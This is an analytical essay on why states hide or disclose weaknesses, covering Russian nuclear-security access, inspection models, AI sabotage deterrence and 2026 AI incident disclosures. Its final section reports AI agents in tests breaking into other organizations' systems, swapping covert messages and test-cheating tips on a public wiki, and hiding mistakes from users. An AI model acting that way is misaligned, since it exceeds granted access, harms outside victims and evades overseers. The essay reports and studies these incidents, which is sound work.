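The best-known cases that Russia acknowledged were ones its own police had solved, which a government can present as successes. Other material surfaced later, and Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that American officials traced the uranium in three smuggling cases to Mayak. The sellers in each case claimed to have more. If they were telling the truth, far more material went missing than Russia's court cases show.

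### What Russia would not show

Access varied enormously from one kind of site to another. The table uses figures that GAO collected in late 2002 and early 2003.

| Kind of site | Access for Americans | Work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites and naval fuel stores | Generally good | 85 of 110 buildings |
| Navy warhead sites | Visits to most sites | First improvements at 33 of 36 sites |
| Chemical weapons stores | Good at the two sites receiving help | Both due for completion in 2003 |
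| Nuclear weapons complex | Obtained or expected at 35 of 133 buildings | 14 of 133 buildings |
| Defence Ministry warhead stores | Two demonstration visits | About a third of the outer fencing, by Russia's account |
| Biological research sites | Many closed | Outer security at 2 of 49 sites |

Russia's weapons complex, ten closed cities where it made and dismantled nuclear weapons, held most of the country's nuclear material. The Americans were therefore making the least progress where they thought the danger was greatest. Russian officials at the complex told GAO's auditors that they would probably never admit Americans to the most sensitive areas. Russia said the restrictions protected its national security, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* testimony of March 2003.

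An access agreement signed in September 2001 mainly set out who could visit, how often and for how long. In some cases it reduced American access. When GAO's auditors asked to see two sites in July 2002, the atomic ministry refused because their names were not on the agreed list, so they met the sites' managers outside.

Russia's Defence Ministry would not tell the Pentagon how many warhead storage sites it had or where they were. It said only that it needed 123 kilometres of fencing for 52 locations. The Pentagon bought the fencing and began delivering it in 1997. In spring 2002 the ministry reported that it had put up 42 kilometres, but would not say where. The ministry lacked the money to hire experienced contractors, and the Pentagon refused to pay for installation at places it could not see.

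The Russian Navy was far more open. It asked the Energy Department for help securing its warheads in 1998, and American teams visited some bases as many as four times. At most of the sites it opened, crews loaded nuclear weapons onto submarines or docked with the weapons aboard. By January 2003 the United States was the more reluctant side. New guidelines in Washington stopped most further help to bases with deployed weapons, because better security might also make Russian nuclear forces more effective.

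Both sides looked for ways to improve security without full access. At Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70), the Energy Department used video and photographs to assess part of a building its staff could not enter. It had earlier spent about $1 million on improvements to a building there that no American had seen. Its later rules would have forbidden this spending. The department also offered to pay for new central storage buildings at some weapons sites, so that Russia could move uranium and plutonium out of secret buildings into one the Americans already knew. Consolidation had worked at a civilian plant in Novosibirsk, where a single new storage building replaced nine dilapidated ones.

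### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses a formal model to examine a problem similar to these disputes. In the model, state B can arm in secret, and state A can respond with war or an arms race. Both would gain from a deal in which B stays unarmed and A gives it better terms in return. B can allow monitoring to show that it is keeping the deal, but A may also learn things that would help it in a conflict.

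A deal therefore has to meet two conditions. A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B does not try it (the *transparency requirement*), and A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the *security requirement*).

This simplified version of the model uses invented numbers. Let τ be the chance that A detects cheating. If B cheats, it gains 6 when A misses the cheating and loses 4 when A detects it. B stays honest when 4τ is at least 6(1 − τ), which means τ is at least 0.6. The deal is worth 5 to A. Attacking B is worth 2 + 4τ to A, which rises with τ because better monitoring also reveals more of B's vulnerabilities. A therefore keeps the deal when τ is at most 0.75, so both sides keep it when τ is from 0.6 to 0.75.

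Suppose the inspected sites contain more of B's other secrets, so that attacking is worth 2 + 6τ to A. A now keeps the deal only if τ is 0.5 or less, but B is still honest only if τ is at least 0.6. No level of monitoring meets both conditions, even though both sides would prefer a deal to an arms race.

If inspectors learned nothing useful for a conflict, the inspected state could let them see everything. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however much that state would gain by cheating undetected. Deals become difficult when there are "colocated" secrets, their term for secrets that inspectors would discover while looking for something else.

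The evidence includes Britain, which hid a real military weakness in the early 1930s. It opposed inspections that might have made limits on armies and air forces possible. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only because other countries did not know. Britain was hiding the weakness partly from France, a friendly country that relied on its protection. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

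Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's obstruction of inspectors the same way. The security office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, so he had good reason to fear what the inspectors would learn. Coe and Vaynman reject the view that he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had banned weapons. Their rejection seems too strong, given what he and several of his officials said, but he could have had both motives.

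The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the problem. An early American proposal would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at any time, but American officials realized that they could not accept such visits themselves. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At a missile factory, inspectors would use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the others.

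### How well the model fits Russia

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the Nunn-Lugar programme, which differs from arms control because the Americans wanted access mainly to design security systems and check that Russia had installed what they had paid for. But the two requirements still applied. The Pentagon could not confirm that 42 kilometres of fence existed without learning where Russia kept its warheads, and anyone planning an attack would want to know those locations.

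The chemical weapons stores fit the model well. Russia had already declared its stockpile and admitted international inspectors, and Pentagon officials said this was why they had good access. Civilian nuclear sites also had fewer military secrets to expose. The video from Snezhinsk and the proposed central stores resemble the missile sensor, since each was a way to give the Americans what they needed while revealing less about everything else.

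The Navy's openness is harder to explain, because a pier where submarines load nuclear missiles seems at least as sensitive as a warehouse. Satellites could already photograph the piers, so a visit may have revealed little new. American officials suggested two other reasons. The Energy Department sent civilian experts to the Navy, whereas the Defence Ministry would have had to admit military personnel from the Pentagon. Russian law may also have treated storage sites as more secret than operational ones.

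Some ministries were hiding past misconduct. The Health Ministry kept Americans out of five biological sites because, in the Pentagon's view, joining the programme would have meant admitting that the sites had once worked on Soviet biological weapons. Officials may also have been embarrassed by poor management. Coe and Vaynman found that Soviet leaders in the 1980s had come to believe their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Russian atomic officials in the 1990s had reason to be embarrassed about thefts and missing inventories, but the records of the access disputes do not show how much this influenced them.

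### Why the cooperation ended

US access improved after 2003 but remained incomplete. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (February 2007) warned that the United States might be unable to check whether Russia was maintaining the new equipment at some warhead sites. In 2010 Russia was still refusing to let the security programmes cover major facilities in three closed cities. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010) called the programmes' future unclear, citing doubts about the commitment of Russia's political leaders.

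GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) describes two stages in the decline that followed. In June 2013 the "umbrella agreement" that provided the legal framework for American help expired, though work on nuclear material continued under a different treaty. In December 2014, after Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States responded with sanctions, Russia announced the end of nearly all the remaining cooperation. The United States had expected to keep helping until 2018. At one site it had already set aside $1 million to move a guard building closer to what the guards protected, but Russia ended cooperation before signing the contract.

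Better finances may have made Russia less willing to put up with foreign visitors. In 2003 Russia was not paying to maintain equipment that the United States had installed, and the Energy Department planned to spend another $171 million on it. Russia's oil income grew strongly in the following years, and Washington was already handing over responsibility for the security systems. But money does not explain well why the final break came in December 2014, when the rouble was collapsing. Some experts GAO later interviewed also doubted that Russia was replacing the lost American funds.

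Renewed rivalry explains that timing much better, since the Russian government was responding to the sanctions. Congress also pulled back, largely prohibiting new spending on nuclear security in Russia from fiscal year 2015, and by 2020 no energy secretary had used the power to waive the ban. But rivalry over Ukraine cannot explain why the umbrella agreement lapsed in 2013 or why GAO had doubts in 2010.

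Resentment at being treated as a recipient of aid could explain the earlier decline. Americans involved in the programme told GAO that Russia would want equal status in any future cooperation and would not want to be seen taking American money. They also said that Russia would discuss nuclear security only alongside nuclear energy and science, where it had more to offer. A few joint projects continued after 2014, including work on Russian security regulations in which the two countries shared costs. This would be consistent with Russia objecting mainly to the donor-recipient relationship, but American law would have had the same effect, because it banned assistance and allowed exchanges between equals. The evidence is also one-sided, since the Russian government refused GAO's requests for interviews.

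Wounded pride and better finances probably weakened the programme, and the conflict over Ukraine ended it. Better finances also made pride matter more, because a government that can pay for its own nuclear security doesn't have to accept foreign help it resents.

### Why Russia could admit this weakness

The United States could gain little bargaining power from Russia's poor security. In Fearon's model, an accident weakens a state's bargaining position by lowering its chance of winning a war. The lack of detectors at the Podolsk plant's doors did not lower Russia's chance of winning a war, but it made it easier for a thief to supply terrorists or a hostile government with uranium. The United States feared this as much as Russia did, and therefore responded to Russia's admissions by offering money instead of demanding concessions.

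Aid reversed the usual incentive to hide weaknesses, because a state that receives money for its weaknesses has reason to exaggerate them. In March 2003, American and Russian officials disagreed in a way that fits this incentive. The Pentagon said that security was adequate at three Russian nerve agent stores that it did not plan to help. The head of the Russian commission in charge of destroying chemical weapons said that security there was poor and that Russia needed more money. GAO agreed with the Russian official, so he may well have been right, but the risk of exaggeration is another reason for donors to insist on seeing the sites.

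The two governments still had to hide the details from thieves, so the United States helped Russia keep its weaknesses secret from everyone else. GAO's 2020 report, for example, is the public version of a classified one, and it leaves out where the Americans had worked and what risks remained.

Russia disclosed most when it feared a third party more than the United States, when it could expect help in return, and when the rivalry was mild. Help and good relations were not enough. In the 1990s Russia accepted American money but kept its weapons plants and warhead stores closed. A shared fear of theft was not enough either. In 2020 independent experts still considered insider theft the greatest threat to Russia's nuclear material, but few Americans had visited the sites in more than five years. Rivals that want to warn each other about AI accidents may face the same limits, especially when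 the details would help the other side as well as protect it.

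## Would a disabling AI mishap weaken a state's bargaining position?

An AI accident might help a country's rival if it disabled systems that the country's forces rely on, whereas a weak fence at a Russian uranium plant did not help the United States in a dispute with Russia. The best-known debate about AI rivalry is not about accidents, but it is relevant because it covers whether governments can see how each other's AI projects are going and what they would do if they could.

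### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that alone had it might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would hesitate to try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage would start with covert tampering and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres.

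Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the prediction into three steps and gives each a probability. China would have to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone (70 percent). It would then have to delay American development by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a theory can be probably wrong even when each of its steps is more likely than not.

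If the theory is right, a government might want its rival to hear about some accidents, such as a ruined training run, since saboteurs have less reason to attack a project that has just failed. Iran had a similar reason to admit serious damage after the 2025 air strikes. But if an accident disables AI that a country's forces already use, such as a targeting system, the country is weaker today and has the usual reason to hide it.

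The state's rival might not believe public reports of the mishap. States that fear sabotage have reason to understate their progress, and falsely reporting that a project had failed would be an easy way to do so.

### Would a rival notice an accident?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can see enough for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he gives four reasons:

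- Outsiders can track chips, computing power and data centres, but progress may come from a better algorithm.
- A breakthrough may happen faster than spies can report it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on the technology.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because the information that reveals a rival's progress can also help a state to copy it.

A government could miss a dangerous AI project or attack a harmless one. For example, it might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was advancing quickly in AI.

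Accidents may be even harder to see than progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. DeepSeek wanted people to know about R1, whereas a company has little reason to announce a failed training run. A data centre repeating a ruined run probably also looks much the same from above as one finishing a good run.

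The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI, raises a different objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The essay compares the theory with the usual conditions for deterrence, including a red line that the other side can monitor and a threat that would stop the unwanted action. AI improves gradually and across many skills at once, and even its developers cannot predict how good the next model will be at finding software flaws. Sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restart or go back to an earlier version after an attack. In the war games described in the essay, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects and both still made progress, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

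If developers can recover from sabotage this way, they can usually recover from accidents too. They would often learn of the damage first and might repair it before a foreign government heard of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Inspectors looking for dangerous projects would also see failed runs and faulty systems, which are colocated secrets in Coe and Vaynman's sense. A state that had suffered an accident would therefore have another reason to keep inspectors out.

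Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their proposals. They think talks, inspections and an agreed order of escalation would reduce the danger, and that vague red lines can still deter. They also describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax", so a well-resourced government could find out what was happening inside them. Delaney also expects China to follow American development closely, but says it might misjudge where that would lead.

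Much of this disagreement matters less for accidents. An intelligence agency may need only one engineer who talks to learn that a training run failed, whereas judging how close a rival is to superintelligence requires interpreting evidence that confuses even the developers. A rival would therefore probably find out about an accident if it had a source inside the laboratory, but might never find out otherwise. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones. If he is right, China could hide a laboratory accident more easily than the United States could.

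Better security would make accidents easier to hide everywhere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that security at large AI projects will improve, and warns that if those projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack.

### How information changes a technology race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how a technology race can lead to disaster without an attack. In their model, two states race to build a powerful military technology, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. Each starts with some research capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level. The winner then uses the technology. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which harms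 both states equally.

Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins without a disaster, the loser gets 1 − η, where η (eta) measures the enmity between them. State A's chance of winning is:

e^(m·kA) ÷ (e^(m·kA) + e^(m·kB))

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how much a small lead in performance matters. When m is 0, the winner is random. When m is very large, the state that performs better almost always wins.

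Suppose A and B are equally capable, η is 0.9 and both choose full safety. Each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If A alone cuts its safety to 0.8, the result depends on m:

- **With m at 1,** A's chance of winning rises only to 55 percent. It expects 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1, or about 0.48, so it loses by cutting corners.
- **With m at 10,** A's chance of winning rises to 88 percent. It expects 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 0.72, so cutting corners pays.

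Information about a rival can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, and the leader can be more careful. If they learn that they are close, both take less care over safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, the race is safer when each state knows the other's capability, as long as m is below 6. Above 6, it is safer when each state knows only its own. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning.

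In the paper's two historical examples, the United States gave its satellite project new priority after Sputnik revealed how close the race was, and rushed to build missiles while it wrongly believed it was behind the Soviet Union. Both examples fit the model, but nobody has measured m for either.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States later conducted its first test even though some physicists still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. An AI race could also become more decisive if automated research lets a small lead grow quickly, which is an assumption of the MAIM argument. In that case, m would be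 high and openness about who was ahead could be dangerous.

### An accident during the race

States can't choose what to disclose in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but its formulas can be extended to a simple case. Suppose m is so high that the better performer always wins, and the two states normally know each other's capability. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard's safety level is (1 − η) times the leader's. The following numbers are invented, and η is again 0.9.

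First, suppose B is behind A by 0.09 and an accident widens the gap to 0.45. If B hides the accident, A thinks the race is close and sets its safety at 0.1, so there is a 90 percent chance of disaster. If B reveals the accident and A believes it, A raises its safety to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. B loses the race in both cases, but revealing the accident raises its expected payoff from 0.01 to 0.05 because a disaster is less likely.

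Suppose B is ahead by 0.45 and an accident cuts its lead to 0.09. If B reveals this, A cuts its safety from 0.05 to 0.01 to try to catch up, and B has to reduce its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead. If B hides the accident, A doesn't speed up, and B can win with a safety level of 0.14. Hiding the accident is slightly better for B here, and it also lowers the risk of disaster from 90 to 86 percent.

These risks are far too high to be forecasts, and the example leaves out bargaining, sabotage and war. But it suggests that a leader has more reason than a laggard to hide an accident. A laggard may also hide one if it is bargaining over something else, such as territory, and expects its rival to demand more after learning of the accident.

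### A public outage lasting hours

Suppose a technical failure takes down a widely used AI service for six hours, and some military offices depend on that service. Users notice at once, so the government cannot hide the outage. A rival that needs weeks to prepare an attack can't exploit it unless its forces are already in position. The outage has almost no effect on the state's chance of winning a war.

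The government might still hide which military units lost service, because a rival could use that information to plan a cyberattack. That would minimize the weakness rather than conceal it, since the outage itself is public. Repeated outages would matter more, because they would show a lasting weakness even though each failure was short.

### A ruined training run

A laboratory eight weeks into training a new model might discover that corrupted data has damaged the model, and only its staff would know. If the last undamaged copy were five days old, the laboratory would lose five days of training and the time it took to find the fault. If the data had been bad from the start, it would lose all eight weeks.

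A state that accidentally loses a new AI model before anyone depends on it can easily hide the loss, but may gain little by hiding it. The accident is barely disabling, because the state's forces still have the older models and its chance of winning a war today is unchanged. The loss matters if a rival is close behind in a decisive race, or if the government was counting on the new model to improve its position in talks later that year.

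A private company would also have reasons of its own for silence, such as embarrassment in front of investors. It might not even tell its government. The government could then overestimate its own strength, as in Davis's model, and outsiders would be wrong to read the silence as a bargaining tactic.

### A fault across military systems

Suppose engineers find a hidden flaw in a model that many military systems use, and replacing the model will take months. Of the three cases, this is the most plausible example of a weakness worth hiding. Outsiders may not notice that the systems are running badly. The weakness could last long enough for a rival to act, and a rival that learned the details might be able to trigger the flaw. If one replacement fixed every system at once, the state would recover suddenly, which is the most dangerous pattern under the commitment problem. Replacing the model one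 system at a time would be safer.

The rival may also know more about a model's flaws than its owner does. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American models, or merely claim to have done so. Even a false claim might stop the United States from trusting its models for sensitive work, because it is hard to prove that a model contains no hidden flaw.

The Pentagon's break with the AI company Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long it takes to replace an AI model. On 3 March 2026, after a dispute over limits on how the military could use Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a six-month phase-out of the company's products. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and the Pentagon had used it in operations against Iran.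 The head of a government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon may have moved faster, since Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September, about six months after the order, that it had almost finished moving its classified work.

A sudden fault would be worse than the phase-out of Claude. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during the phase-out, but it might have to switch off a dangerous model at once. It now has more substitutes, though. In August it added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A substitute helps less if the software around the faulty model has to be rebuilt. Parts of Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied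 on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool.

Hegseth's order also shows that a government may openly give up an AI system that many of its own staff consider the best available. He may have thought the loss was small, or cared more about the dispute with the company. A forced replacement on this scale would be hard to keep secret in the United States anyway, since officials and contractors talked to reporters about this one within weeks.

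| | Public outage | Ruined training run | Fault across military systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visibility** | Immediate | Low without a source in the laboratory | Low at first, higher once replacement begins |
| **Duration** | Hours | Days to months | Months |
| **Exploitability** | Very low | Low, except in a close race | High if the rival learns the flaw and few substitutes exist |
| **Effect on the chance of winning** | Almost none | None today, possibly some later | Uncertain, possibly large |
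| **Fit with the conditions for concealment** | Poor | Partial: easy to hide, little to exploit | Good, while secrecy lasts |

### How much armed forces depend on AI

The evidence for "possibly large" in the table is thin. Military Times reports that American forces use AI for targeting weapons, planning operations and analysing information, and calls these tools essential. But in its examples of what happened as staff stopped using Claude, the effects were much milder. Some officials went back to searching data with Microsoft Excel, and software developers were frustrated. These accounts come mostly from anonymous staff and from contractors, some of whom sell related services. They show that losing a model slows work and costs money, but they don't measure how many targets analysts missed or how much longer planning took.

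To estimate how much losing its AI would change its chances of winning a war, a government would need to compare units working with and without AI under realistic conditions. It would probably keep the results secret, leaving a rival unsure how much the accident mattered even if the rival knew exactly what had failed. The rival would also need to know whether the affected forces could still work without AI. A force that adopted AI two years ago may still have people who remember the old methods, but after twenty years it may not.

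### Reasons to tell a rival

A state that discovers a dangerous fault may learn that its rival is about to make the same mistake. It has a reason to warn the rival only if the rival's accident would hurt it too. If the mistake would only ruin a training run, a selfish government would let its rival make it. If the mistake could release a model that attacks computers around the world, a warning protects both countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version of their race in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then invest less in safety. Each gets less benefit from its own precautions, because even a winner that took every precaution could suffer from the loser's mistake.

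The other reason to disclose an accident is that a rival may mistake it for an attack. In a joint dialogue reported in BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University warned that a defensive AI system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might take the response for a deliberate attack. One of the Chinese participants, Tianjiao Jiang, proposed a military hotline for explaining whether an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. In *US v China*, Alpert similarly warns that AI systems could carry out hostile acts that no political leader ordered.

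A faulty AI system can also mislead people into acting aggressively. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to produce an intelligence report that wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. If they had boarded it, China would have seen an attack on its shipping. To explain the mistake, the United States would have had to admit that its intelligence staff relied on a tool that could make such errors.

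A country that has an accident can also mistake it for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training are hard to predict even without bugs, so a disappointing model could look like foreign sabotage. If rivals sabotaged each other as often as they did in MIRI's war games, that suspicion would be reasonable, and a government might retaliate for an ordinary engineering failure. It could ask its rival first, but that would reveal the failure, and the rival would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty.

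A state that attacks by accident faces the same problem, since a deliberate attacker would also claim it was an accident. System logs might show whether it was, but they could also reveal how the system works and how to make it fail again. A state can sometimes fix its own systems before warning a rival about a mistake the rival might repeat. But it may have to explain an apparent attack within minutes, while it is still weakened and may not yet know what went wrong.

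## How AI incidents were disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself.) Over the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged that their models had entered other organizations' systems during tests. Nobody had ordered these break-ins, so they resemble the accidental attacks that a government might have to explain to a rival.

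| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim or a government was told | When the public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press, then Google |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
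| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warnings from May | 20 July, after the victim had noticed | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Meta: one company | Unclear | By early August | Unclear | Early August | Meta confirmed it |
| OpenAI: six cases of misbehaviour | From October 2025 | Between May and August for most | Mostly no outside victim | 16 September | OpenAI |
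| Trajectory Labs: Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Unclear | Epoch AI noticed by itself | By 16 November | Both organizations |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate one of their own tests. They compared findings with Hugging Face on 20 July and saw that the same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

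OpenAI could not have stayed silent for long, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Hugging Face also published a technical account in July (Fortune, 2026), which made it harder for OpenAI to understate what had happened.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May a team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and decided not to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. Staff shut the store down and made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later. According to the report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. If a foreign government had asked OpenAI's leaders in June whether their agents were under control,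 the leaders might have honestly given a wrong answer, like the uninformed leaders in Davis's model.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings in its own report, but readers have to rely mainly on the company's account of what its staff knew and when.

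### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare system and retrieved some files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and it emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September.

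That was 84 days after the break-in, but OpenAI may have been unaware of it for the first 55. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. OpenAI attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said that it was better to warn people even with partial information.

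Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had found the incident while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face affair, and by October it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of similar problems. A decision to hide one government's case could easily have leaked, because so many employees were involved in the review.

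The Australian government also wanted to control the timing of disclosure. Its technicians confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline. Three days later the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". A briefing for the responsible minister warned of media interest. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the break-in on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The government therefore delayed the news by about a week, while its staff were still checking logs and making repairs. That work and the prospect of bad publicity are enough to explain the delay, without assuming that the government was hiding the weakness from a foreign rival.

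### Incidents that outsiders exposed

OpenAI was less open about a German wiki for programmers, which its agents had used since May to exchange messages, including tips for cheating on tests. In late August two researchers looking for signs of unauthorized AI activity found more than 15,000 edits there. According to the Reuters account in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face incident. Four people told Reuters that legal advisers and others had resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

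OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI may have sincerely believed this, since the agents were editing a site that anyone could edit. But it would also have stayed silent if it feared more bad publicity. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after others had reported it.

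The day after the Reuters report, OpenAI said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. On 16 September it published six more cases, including one or more in which models had hidden mistakes from users. Most involved no break-in. OpenAI published the cases 38 to 114 days after discovering them, based on the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Under its new rules, it aims to publish cases within six business days if they need no further investigation. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* pointed out that the process is still internal and voluntary.

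The three break-ins by Anthropic's models resulted from a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Irregular's test machines were connected to the internet, but the models had been told they weren't. In August, Martin (2026) reported that Irregular would not say whether other clients had had the same problem (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed the May intrusions by its own models only in September, after press reports. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* describes Google's intrusions as the first known case of an AI leaving a test and entering real systems, but Anthropic's incidents date back to April.

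In the most recent case, Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. The agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, another research organization, which noticed and set up a channel for them to contact its staff. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* relays both organizations' accounts. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

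### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which California State Assembly analysts describe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control over a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, but only if someone dies or is injured. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that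 the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for incidents in which a model could break into someone else's systems (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. The state may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but those copies may omit trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the state will publish a report on the incidents reported to it. A developer could therefore obey the law fully without a foreign government learning which of the developer's systems had failed.

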